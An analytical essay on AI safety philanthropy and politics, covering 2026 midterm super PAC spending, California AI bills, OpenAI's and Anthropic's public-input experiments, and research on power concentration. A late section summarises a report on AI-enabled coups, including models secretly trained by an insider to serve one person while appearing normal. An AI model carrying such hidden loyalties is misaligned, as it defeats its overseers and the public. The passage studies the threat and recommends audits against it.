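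Anthropic (2026) stipulated that Public First Action could use its $40 million donation only for public education and policy work, and not to influence any candidate's election. Public First Action passed about $24 million to its super PACs, and if it kept to the condition, that money came from other donors. But the condition matters less than it seems to, because a group that can pay its policy staff with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

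Very little of this money can be traced to the donors who built the field. US charities may not support or oppose candidates, so a foundation's grants can't legally pay for campaign ads. Curi mentions Coefficient only as a longtime funder of AI safety groups. The donors Curi names are two AI researchers and Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community. Moskovitz or Tallinn could be among Public First Action's unnamed donors, but nobody outside the group can check.

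Some of the $48 million isn't really AI safety money. Curi's total includes Guardrails Alliance, which Gage classes with the "AI populists", who think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself. When teachers' unions fund such a campaign, labor is entering AI politics with its own money.

### What the election money achieved

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's main AI safety bill, was running. Stan reports that Public First spent about $15 million for Bores and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, which together is slightly more than Sledge's total. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

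After that the industry became cautious. Days before the general election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future entered three such races and lost them all. It spent the most, $4.8 million, on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who called Graham "Data Center Darline," won the seat.

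All five candidates whom Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election lost, as did all six whom a similar group, Tomorrow Together, opposed. But most of these candidates were Republicans, and Democrats won control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). A super PAC can also improve its record by choosing races its side is already likely to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) found that the crypto industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

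Public First's results are a better test, because it supported candidates from both parties. The Democrats it backed won and the Republicans mostly lost, which suggests that party mattered much more than money spent on AI safety. The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, is harder to explain by party, because Democrats don't usually lose in a Democratic wave. Some Democrats had warned that targeting members of their own party could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate AI.

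### Which harms the public ranks first

Polls differ widely on how much voters care about AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5 percent of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll shortly before the election named AI or data centers as the most important issue in their vote. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. These results are compatible because voters in the first poll could name only one issue, while those in the second were asked about AI directly, and a voter can consider many issues major. Hashim and colleagues think AI mattered mainly by adding to worries about corruption, lost jobs and electricity bills.

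The charge depends more on which of AI's harms people fear most. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found in 2025 that the public ranked existential risk last, below job losses and damage to human relationships. According to Transformer, extinction came last in every demographic group. Seismic also endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, so it had no obvious reason to understate public concern about extinction.

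A poll commissioned by the Future of Life Institute seems to count against the charge. *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports that 69 percent of 1,004 likely voters wanted to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be developed safely. The same share chose preventing AI monopolies and sharing the benefits over a statement that concentration is natural. But respondents agreed with nearly everything in the declaration, so the poll is a poor guide to their priorities. It also took place three weeks after the coalition met to ratify the text, so it could show approval of the agenda but probably did little to shape its contents.

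The Seismic ranking supports the value claim because the public put the donors' first priority last. A defender can reply that popularity is not evidence about danger, and that people may rank extinction last only because they think it is unlikely. That is a good argument for warning people, but a weaker one for letting a few donors decide which warning everyone hears.

Campaigners have started to change their message. When the institute published the declaration, its president, Anthony Aguirre, talked about children, lost jobs and the power of "a handful of billionaires" rather than extinction. This could be read as donors finally responding to the public, or as a way of recruiting people for a different cause. John Sherman, who runs an AI safety campaign called GuardRail Now, told Transformer that extinction is his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination."

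Within the field, the commentator Anton Leicht opposes such coalitions because he fears that a campaign on many issues would drop extinction once legislators start to bargain. His argument is another reason, unrelated to a donor's wealth, to leave labor out. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks AI safety can't beat the industry's money without allies among people who worry about jobs, surveillance and data centers. If he is right, leaving labor out is also bad strategy, even for someone who cares only about extinction.

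### David Sacks's opposite complaint

David Sacks thinks the donors have done far too much to stir up the public. He says a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires manufactured distrust of AI to get regulation. As evidence he cites a poll in which 83 percent of people in China and 39 percent in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He blames the difference on "propaganda money".

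The poll can't support that conclusion, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides the presence of AI safety donors. The Seismic finding is also a problem for Sacks. If a decade of donations had created the public's fears, people would probably fear what the donors fear. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made this point to Roytburg, saying that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss. Until recently, donors also spent most of their money on persuading elite institutions, which is an unlikely way to frighten the public.

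Sacks's complaint has become more plausible since he made it in November 2025. Besides the advertisements and the paid creators, there is now a pledge from the Tarbell Center, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, to spend $10 million on journalism about AI by the end of 2027 (Tani 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Some of this money may well change opinions, but it came too late to explain the distrust Sacks was complaining about.

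The left-wing critics and Sacks agree that a few donors have too much influence over the debate, but disagree about which way those donors push it. If Sacks is right that the donors want strict regulation of AI companies, the win-win argument fits them poorly. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who campaigns on AI risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety may be "too reticent to propose solutions that would hurt the AI companies too much."

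According to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Sacks described the panic over AI in September 2026 as a political ploy for the major players and suggested that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher was "orchestrated". His complaint would support the win-win argument if regulation protects the largest companies from competition, because a donor with shares in one of them could then support regulation and profit. But the major players disagree. OpenAI's president helped to fund Leading the Future while Anthropic funded its opponents, and he withdrew a second $25 million partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. Sacks isn't neutral either, since he invests in technology companies and has started his own AI super PAC.

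### Whether paying for elections is democratic

In one respect, election spending gives the public more control than think tanks and fellowships do, because voters can reject a super PAC's candidate but not a fellow in a senator's office. New York's primary voters rejected Bores despite the $15 million that Public First spent on him.

Eliosoff also defends the donations by arguing that if only the industry pays for elections, voters may never hear a candidate argue for regulation, and that donors who match the industry's money make it possible for candidates to do so. He began donating because he saw how crypto money had influenced candidates in 2024 and feared that politicians would keep quiet about AI if a rich opponent was waiting to punish them.

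Koltai studied more than 300 online video campaigns and found that ads from both networks, Leading the Future and Public First, often didn't mention AI. Groups funded by Leading the Future praised one candidate for fighting "MAGA", Trump's movement, and another for being a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also changed what they said about Trump to suit the audience. Voters persuaded by ads that left out AI helped to choose AI policy without knowing it.

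Secrecy makes this worse, because Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that a super PAC's money can decide who is able to mount a serious campaign. It counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors on both sides. Its objection applies equally to Anthropic and Leading the Future, whatever their intentions. The Pro-Human declaration's signatories similarly oppose undue influence by AI companies over the rules that govern them. Anthropic's $40 million for a group that promotes AI rules is hard to reconcile with that principle, even if the rules are good.

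Voters controlled data centers much more directly. On election day they decided 41 local measures, and 40 went against the industry. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) describes moratoriums and bans, including one that Edgewater, Florida, wrote into its city charter. These votes changed what companies may build and where. None of the declaration's 33 principles mentions data centers.

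## Two kinds of AI bill in California: frontier safety and workplace rules

In 2024 and 2025 California's legislature passed two bills that AI safety groups wanted, SB 1047 and SB 53, with rules for companies that train the most powerful models. It also passed one that unions wanted, SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", with rules for employers that manage staff with software. Outside groups can sponsor a California bill, which usually means they help write it and lobby for it. Legislative staff publish the names of a bill's sponsors, supporters and opponents.

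| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | SB 7 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Developers of models that cost over $100m to train | Developers of the largest models; most duties only above $500m in revenue | Nearly all employers, public and private |
| Main duties | Safety plans, off-switches and audits; no release of models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Publish safety plans and risk reports; report serious incidents | Tell workers about automated systems; no firing or discipline by software alone |
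| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, Encode | Economic Security California Action, Encode, Secure AI Project | California Federation of Labor Unions |
| Largest fine | 30% of the model's development cost (June 2024 version) | $1m per violation | $500 |
| Governor Gavin Newsom's decision | Veto | Signature | Veto |

### The frontier bills

Of the two, SB 1047 was much tougher. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the June version, a first violation could cost a developer 10 percent of what it had spent on the model, not counting labor. For a $200 million model, a first violation could cost $20 million and a second $60 million. The state Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that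 AI rules had to be based on empirical evidence and keep up with the technology.

He then asked a group of experts for advice. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on their report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls the new bill "very light-touch". To satisfy opponents, Wiener dropped independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

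SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage, so mass layoffs don't count. The committee's staff listed labor market disruption among AI's risks and called the possible effects on inequality and democracy "profound", but the bill doesn't require developers to address any of these.

Anthropic supported SB 53, writing that it "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow." A reform that requires so little change from its corporate supporter fits the win-win argument well. Anthropic argued that competition might otherwise tempt companies to cut back on safety, and commitments they easily meet today may become harder to keep. Two of SB 53's three sponsors had first asked for the tougher bill, so the final text is better evidence of what Newsom and the industry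 would accept than of what those sponsors wanted.

### The workplace bill

SB 7 covered software that helps employers decide on pay, schedules, tasks, discipline or dismissal. The final version, set out in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025), required employers to give workers written notice of such software. It also barred them from relying on software alone to discipline or fire someone or to cut a gig worker off from an app. If an employer relied primarily on software for one of these decisions, a human had to review the result along with other evidence, such as personnel files.

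Like SB 53, the bill became much weaker as it moved through the legislature. Amendments removed workers' right to appeal, their right to sue and a ban on using software to predict their behavior. Employers still objected that it covered even simple scheduling tools. Newsom agreed, criticizing "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools." He also wanted to wait and see how well forthcoming privacy regulations worked.

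About 70 organizations registered opposition to SB 7, which would have applied to almost every employer. They included Uber and the state's hospitals, winegrape growers and association of counties. Eight organizations registered opposition to SB 53, which applies to a handful of companies.

Senators also voted differently on the two bills. The Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, and SB 7 by 28 to 9 in September. All nine senators who opposed SB 7 had voted for SB 53. SB 53 needed only 21 votes and would have had 28 without those nine, so safety groups did not have to stay away from labor to protect its majority. Wiener voted for SB 7 himself.

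### Public computing and whistleblowers

Unlike the workplace bills, both frontier bills propose public ownership. They would have the state plan CalCompute, a publicly owned computer cluster that academics and start-ups could use for AI research. Training leading models takes more computing power than universities can afford, so without public machines, researchers depend on companies for access.

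SB 53 assigns the planning of CalCompute to a 14-member consortium. Universities and national laboratories get four seats, technology experts four, public-interest groups three and labor organizations three. The consortium must also recommend how CalCompute can prioritize employing the state's existing public workforce. As of June 2024, the plan in SB 1047 called for consultants and did not mention unions.

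CalCompute is therefore a small piece of predistribution, and it gives labor a formal role. But SB 53 doesn't fund any computers. It requires only a plan, due by January 1, 2027, and only if the legislature provides the money. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) puts the cost of the plan at $2.5 million, while the companies that SB 53 covers spend hundreds of millions on their most advanced models. The University of California, the preferred home for the cluster, may accept private donations for it. If the legislature leaves most of the cost to donors, the publicly owned cluster could depend on the same people whose influence worries the critics.

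The whistleblower rules give some AI workers power against their employers. A developer may not punish employees who work on safety risks for telling the state attorney general that the company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law's disclosure rules. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. But the law gives no new protection to an engineer who reports that data labelers are underpaid.

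Late amendments also removed contractors from the protection, including outside auditors and people hired to attack models to find flaws. SB 7, however, covered independent contractors. TechEquity Action, which supported both bills, told legislators about tech contract workers whose pay or workload depended on automated reviews they couldn't inspect, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 7* (2025).

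### The sponsors and their money

Public records contain little information about who paid for the campaigns behind these bills. Legislative analyses don't list a sponsor's donors, and advocacy nonprofits generally don't have to disclose them. California's lobbying reports list the bills a group worked on, but not how much it spent on each. Open Philanthropy has funded the Center for AI Safety, the research nonprofit associated with one of SB 1047's sponsors, but that doesn't show that the money paid for lobbying.

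Of the bill's sponsors, Economic Security California Action fits the charge least. It is part of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed incomes and against monopolies. Chris Hughes, another co-founder of Facebook, helped start the project. The California group's director, Teri Olle, supported SB 1047 in a California Senate press release as a way to hold large technology companies accountable for their "unchecked power" and to let the public decide how AI benefits society. The June 2024 version of the bill also required developers selling access to their models to publish uniform prices and not discriminate unlawfully among customers, a rule that would appeal to such a group.

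Olle's group, which is devoted to redistribution, was one of three sponsors of each frontier bill, so it helped lead both campaigns. It could have joined because it saw the bills as a check on corporate power, without sharing its partners' view of extinction. That would still be an alliance, though the group added no tax or income program to either bill.

### Unions that backed the safety bills

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and two women's groups, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, asked Newsom to sign SB 1047. The Verge published their letters in *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI* (2024). More than 120 actors and producers sent their own letter, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*.

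Newsom had recently signed two laws on digital replicas of performers, both of which SAG-AFTRA had pushed for. The actors and producers thanked him for those laws but wrote that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it’s about protecting everyone." They asked for the bill as citizens who feared the technology rather than as workers with a claim on its profits.

The September 2025 list of SB 53's supporters includes the California Federation of Labor Unions, the service workers' union SEIU California and the state's Iron Workers, but not SAG-AFTRA. The Assembly committee's analysis gives Anthropic's reasons for supporting the bill but not the unions'. Two likely reasons are the labor seats on the CalCompute consortium and the whistleblower rules.

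### Whether safety groups backed the workplace bill

None of the 55 supporters on SB 7's final list is an AI safety group. The list does not include SB 53's three sponsors or two of its supporters, the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research. Only five organizations appear on the final Senate lists for both bills: the Labor Federation, SEIU California, TechEquity Action, Omidyar Network and the California Democratic Party. Omidyar Network and TechEquity belong to the other group of funders and grantees, the one around Humanity AI.

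A letter of support costs almost nothing, so lack of money can't explain the safety groups' absence from the lists. The lists don't show informal lobbying, but registering a position is the normal way to help a bill. None of the safety groups registered opposition to SB 7 either.

Self-interest or outlook could explain this silence. Donors who employ people might dislike SB 7, and groups devoted to preventing catastrophes might see it as outside their work. Self-interest is the weaker explanation, because a donor who owned part of a frontier AI company had much more to lose from SB 1047, with its fines in the tens of millions, than from a workplace bill with a $500 penalty. Economic Security California Action plainly cares about economic power, yet it didn't sign either, so a missing signature may only mean that a group left the bill to the unions.

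#### Did labor have comparable money?

Nobody can say which side spent more without lobbying totals for each bill. Labor had income that didn't depend on foundations. HR Dive reports that the Labor Federation represents more than 1,300 unions with 2.3 million members. One extra dollar a month from each member would raise $27.6 million a year. But unions must also pay for contract negotiations, strikes and campaigns on other subjects, while an AI safety group can spend its whole budget on AI.

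### The 2026 workplace laws

In 2026 labor tried again. According to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), its leaders told Newsom that nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, and he signed seven of them. The two he vetoed would have protected health care workers.

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) named the sponsors of the main bills he signed that September:

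| Law | What it does | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Requires human oversight when employers use AI to fire or discipline workers | Labor Federation, Teamsters |
| SB 951 | Gives workers more information about layoffs caused by AI; orders a state study of AI and hiring | Labor Federation |
| AB 1331 | Bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Labor Federation, Teamsters |
| AB 1883 | Bans AI that infers workers' emotions, and the collection of their neural data | Labor Federation, Teamsters |
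| AB 1979 | Keeps clinical decisions with licensed professionals | California Nurses Association |
| SB 928 | Stops California State University from replacing faculty with AI | California Faculty Association |
| AB 2148 | Requires public school employees and contractors to be human | California Federation of Teachers |
| AB 1609 | Gives customers a human representative within 15 minutes of asking | Communications Workers of America |

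The bills' sponsors are all unions. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, said the bills had passed despite a multimillion-dollar corporate lobbying campaign against them. Labor's main advantage was probably that it could offer political support a presidential candidate would want, which no AI safety group could do.

The text of SB 947 may also have helped. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, describes rules for firing and discipline that closely resemble those in SB 7. When Newsom vetoed SB 7, he wrote that he shared the concern about firing and discipline decisions, and he objected mainly to the bill's wider notices and limits.

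Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the laws "a breakthrough moment in tech policy" in an interview for *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026). The eight laws give workers and the state binding power over how employers use AI, which is what the critics mean by democratic control. But none of them taxes AI profits or gives workers a share of them, so even if AI safety groups had supported every one, they would have done nothing for redistribution in the strict sense.

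### What one state can show about alliances

The California bills support a limited form of the allocation claim. Safety groups put their names and effort into preventing catastrophes and left workplace rules to unions, while unions worked on both. This is evidence of the safety groups' priorities, but not of hostility to labor. Encode, a sponsor of both frontier bills, also organized five open letters against a federal proposal to block state AI laws for ten years. It calls its role in defeating the proposal "instrumental". If that is right, a safety group helped preserve states' ability to pass AI laws, which labor relied on in 2026.

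This case counts against the crowding-out argument. The legislature passed SB 53, the frontier safety bill, and SB 7, labor's workplace bill, in the same week of September 2025, and legislative staff recorded no trade between them. Newsom signed only SB 53 that year, but his message vetoing SB 7 didn't mention SB 53, and a year later he signed a narrower version of the workplace bill.

California is a poor guide to the whole field. Many of the leading AI companies are based there, its unions are strong, and one governor with national ambitions decided whether each bill became law. Other legislatures have also written frontier safety bills differently. In 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which protected contractors who blow the whistle and set fines of up to $30 million. Where unions are weak, legislators may not sponsor a workplace AI bill unless a foundation pays for the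 campaign, so the absence of safety donors would matter much more there than it did in California.

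## Public input experiments and research on concentrated power

California's 2026 workplace laws bind employers, but when OpenAI and Anthropic asked ordinary people to help write rules for AI, both companies kept the right to ignore the answers. The companies paid for these experiments themselves. AI safety donors have instead funded research on how AI could let a few people seize power, or could slowly leave most people with too little power to protect themselves.

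### A ladder of participation

Sherry Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) sorts forms of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal program for poor neighborhoods. Her eight rungs also fit the rules that an AI company sets for its chatbot:

| Rung | What it would mean for a chatbot's rules | Arnstein's grouping |
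|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | An advisory board exists to win support for rules already written | Nonparticipation |
| 2. Therapy | The company treats objections to AI as something to cure | Nonparticipation |
| 3. Informing | The company publishes its rules | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | The company asks for opinions and promises nothing | Tokenism |
| 5. Placation | Members of the public sit on a board that the company can overrule | Tokenism |
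| 6. Partnership | The company has to negotiate the rules with the public's representatives | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | The public's representatives hold most of the votes | Citizen power |
| 8. Citizen control | The public's representatives run the process themselves | Citizen power |

Whoever writes the questions also has power. Arnstein described surveys in which poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds. Most of them didn't know what else they could ask for, and she thought playgrounds might have ranked lower if the mothers had known that free health insurance was an option.

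### OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI systems should follow. The money came from OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which Open Philanthropy had once funded. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) asked each team to involve at least 500 people. Its sample questions included whether a chatbot should give medical advice and how it should describe the views of public figures.

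OpenAI limited the grants to rules for how its models behave, because it could test such rules by comparing two versions of a model. It acknowledged that people could also use a democratic process to decide questions about AI's economic impact and how its benefits are distributed, the subjects that critics accuse donors of neglecting.

According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied for grants, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose ten. Each team recruited its own participants. Most had serious trouble reaching people with little internet access, and some found that the people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which skewed the results in its favor.

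The teams also combined opinions in different ways. One let people show how strongly they felt by spreading voting tokens over many statements. Another, Collective Dialogues, looked for policies that opposing groups could both accept. Every guideline it produced with American participants had the support of more than 72 percent of Democrats, Republicans and independents, even on vaccines. But its sessions always included a few people who thought it wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, and the majority outvoted them.

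None of this bound OpenAI, which had said at the start that the results were not intended to be binding, "at least for now". It did set up a team called Collective Alignment to build public input into its models.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that team's first large survey. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English, ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The model's rankings matched the people's about 80 percent of the time. Since OpenAI had previously trained that model on data about human preferences, some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the Model Spec.

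Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and an internal review adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI published its decisions but didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also warned that public input was less likely to change the rules that rank highest in the Model Spec. Both the grants and the survey count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, although the survey changed some of the rules.

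### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic trained a model on principles that members of the public had written. Its training method, Constitutional AI, uses a list of principles called a constitution. A second AI model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution for its chatbot, Claude. For this experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, asked about 1,000 American adults to write another.

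#### Who took part

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, report a sample of 1,002 people that matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region. They could not balance it by race because the survey company didn't track that. They also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, after pilot participants submitted confused or irrelevant statements. They argue that this exclusion did little harm, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then.

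The filter was stricter than that figure suggests. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. This would have excluded, for example, a cashier who might lose a job to AI but had never thought about it.

#### How the organizers combined the votes

Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" through Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote. They could add their own statements after 30 votes. The organizers wrote the first 21 statements, and participants contributed 1,127 more.

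Moderators then removed statements that were duplicates, offensive, nonsensical or impossible to carry out by changing the constitution, which left 275. One of the rejected statements would have barred people with criminal records from using AI. That is a bad rule, but it was also an attempt to decide who gets access to the technology, and the experiment gave participants no way to make such decisions.

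Polis found two groups with different opinions. The organizers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of each group that agreed with it:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. The rule protects minorities, but it can exclude a statement with more overall support than one it includes. Suppose group A contains 80 percent of the participants and group B the rest. If 95 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B support a statement, it has 88 percent support overall, but it scores 0.57 and fails. A statement that 86 percent of each group supports is slightly less popular, but it scores 0.74 and passes.

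This is a sensible way to find rules that nearly everyone can accept, but it filters out political disagreement. A statement asking AI to put the common good above individual rights failed, and so did one asking it to put individual liberty above collective welfare. A statement about who should profit from AI would probably have failed for the same reason, even if the moderators had let it through.

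#### What changed in the model

The organizers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. They stopped at 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. About half of the concepts in the public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities than Anthropic did.

Anthropic then trained two small research models that differed only in their constitutions. They scored almost the same on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, including disability. It was also slightly less likely to answer opinion polls as Americans do, whatever their politics. Huang and colleagues think this is because it refused to give an opinion more often.

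Neither model became a product, but in March 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

The participants' votes settled most of the research model's rules, which gave them something close to partnership over it. Anthropic only consulted them about Claude and decided for itself what to adopt.

### Whether consultation only lends legitimacy

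Arnstein thought that participation without power does harm because it lets officials claim they considered all sides while only some benefit. She called participation that stops at consultation a "window-dressing ritual".

The AI experiments give this objection some support. OpenAI calls greater legitimacy a key goal of its 2025 survey. Two of the teams it funded in 2023 found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI. People can therefore gain confidence in a process that gives them no power over the outcome. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the ways "to help keep humanity in control of how AI is used", but a survey followed by an internal review gives the public less control than that phrase suggests.

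The organizers anticipated much of this. OpenAI warned its applicants about "participation washing", or using public involvement to make a decision look more democratic than it is. It also said the grants should complement government regulation rather than replace it. Huang and colleagues admit they didn't address public input into how AI companies govern themselves, and that their work could distract from it.

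There is also a positive case for these experiments. Somebody has to write a chatbot's rules, and the Collective Intelligence Project says that without alternatives "private defaults become global rules". Its *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* presents the experiment as a first step, and the group hopes such processes will be adopted for widely used models. Arnstein herself describes a useful consultation. Planners in Denver wanted to teach poor residents to be better consumers, but the residents explained that the expensive local shops also gave them credit. The planners dropped the classes and agreed to create new lenders.

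These replies are convincing for questions such as how a chatbot should talk about vaccines, where a company may not know what people want and loses little by listening. They are weaker when the public and the company want different things. To show that it was sharing power, a company would have to ask a question whose answer could cost it a lot of money and promise beforehand to follow the result. Neither company did so in these experiments.

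The fact that companies ran the experiments is weak evidence about donors' motives, because a foundation can't put a citizens' assembly's conclusions into Claude without Anthropic's help. Even Anthropic's team doubted that it could have trained the models without the people who invented the method. But a foundation wouldn't need a company's permission to pay for an assembly that advises a legislature.

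### AI-enabled coups

In April 2025 the research nonprofit Forethought published a report by Tom Davidson and two colleagues on how a small group could use AI to seize a government. Until now, a coup has needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the country running, so it can fail if enough of them refuse. Advanced AI could do their work without refusing.

The report describes three ways in which this could happen:

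- **Open loyalty.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey the head of state rather than the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside an AI company trains its models to serve that person while they appear to behave normally. The army and the government then adopt the models.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI that is far ahead of everyone else's and use it to plan, hack or build weapons.

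Davidson also discussed a slower process in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), in which an elected leader could use AI to weaken courts, the press and the opposition step by step.

The report recommends that companies and governments prohibit AI systems from assisting with coups, that auditors check AI systems for secret loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the most powerful systems. Checking for secret loyalties is alignment research, so in this case a technical fix would protect democracy directly. The other measures would restrict AI companies, their leaders, and heads of government. They could keep the public from losing the power it has, though they would not move it up Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation.

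### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose power without a coup or an AI rebellion, even if every AI system does what its users want. It concludes that alignment research on individual systems is not enough. This is close to the critics' objection to technical fixes, but it comes from people who work on AI risk. Donors don't deserve all the credit for the work, since the researchers' employers include universities and a British government research agency.

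The argument about governments has four steps:

1. Governments depend on their citizens for taxes, labor and soldiers.
2. This dependence gives governments a reason to educate people, protect them and grant them rights, in addition to the pressure of elections.
3. If AI does most of the work, governments will get most of their money from AI companies, and machines can also staff the police and the army.
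4. Governments then lose less by neglecting or repressing citizens, so voting and protest become weaker.

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from workers. If bad schools and political repression reduce what workers earn and pay in taxes by a quarter, the government loses $20 billion. If AI companies later supply $90 billion and workers only $10 billion, the same policies cost it $2.5 billion. The government then has less financial reason to avoid those policies, even if it is no crueler than before.

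Kulveit and colleagues' main evidence comes from "rentier states", whose income comes from sources such as oil rather than taxes on their citizens. These governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and people who pay no taxes have less reason to demand a say in government.

#### Why redistribution might not be enough

Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI companies to give everyone an income could make the political problem worse. People who live on government payments have little leverage over the government, while the government can threaten to cut them off. But Kulveit and colleagues don't reject redistribution, and their proposals include taxing income from AI, partly to subsidize human work.

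*Position* (2026) uses the same argument to support a tax on AI use, which it says governments should pass before they lose any reason to care about their citizens. It overstates the case by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia is a better example of how redistribution can succeed without democracy, since many of its citizens live comfortably but can't vote out their government. A tax on AI would also make governments depend on AI for revenue, which is part of the problem the tax is meant to solve.

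Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained a strong one, which supports the argument for acting early. If institutions built before the money arrives can survive it, bargaining rights and limits on government power may matter more now than the exact size of a future payment.

#### Objections

Pensioners do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet elected governments treat them well because they vote. This suggests that elections can protect people whom the state doesn't need. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state does need. The disagreement is about whether voting can protect people on its own or only while the state depends on human workers. Past cases can't settle this, because states in all of them still needed a great deal of human work.

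*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios in which people gradually lose power for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. Mass unemployment could lead to unrest, or leave too few customers to pay for new data centers. Either might slow AI development while people could still change course. But a government with automated police would be harder to frighten with unrest, so this objection is strongest for the early stages.

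### How much donors spend on it

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute invited proposals for work against the concentration of power through AI. Smaller sums appear in Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, which lists grants by experts to whom Manifund gives budgets. Coefficient's technical grants are far larger:

| Work | Amount |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's call on power concentration, 2024 | Up to $4m |
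| Forethought, from five Manifund experts, 2026 | $365,000 |
| Feature film about gradual disempowerment, through Manifund, 2025 | $100,000 |
| Transluce, for "scalable democratic oversight" of AI, through Manifund, 2026 | $40,000 |
| Coefficient's call for technical research, 2025 | About $40m |
| All of Coefficient's technical safety research, 2025 | $157m |

The first four amounts total about $4.5 million, equal to 3 percent of Coefficient's technical research funding in 2025. The percentage is rough, because the grants cover different years and donors may have funded such work elsewhere. The total also includes all of Forethought's $365,000, although the group studies many other questions about superintelligence. Reports on coups cost far less than experiments on large models.

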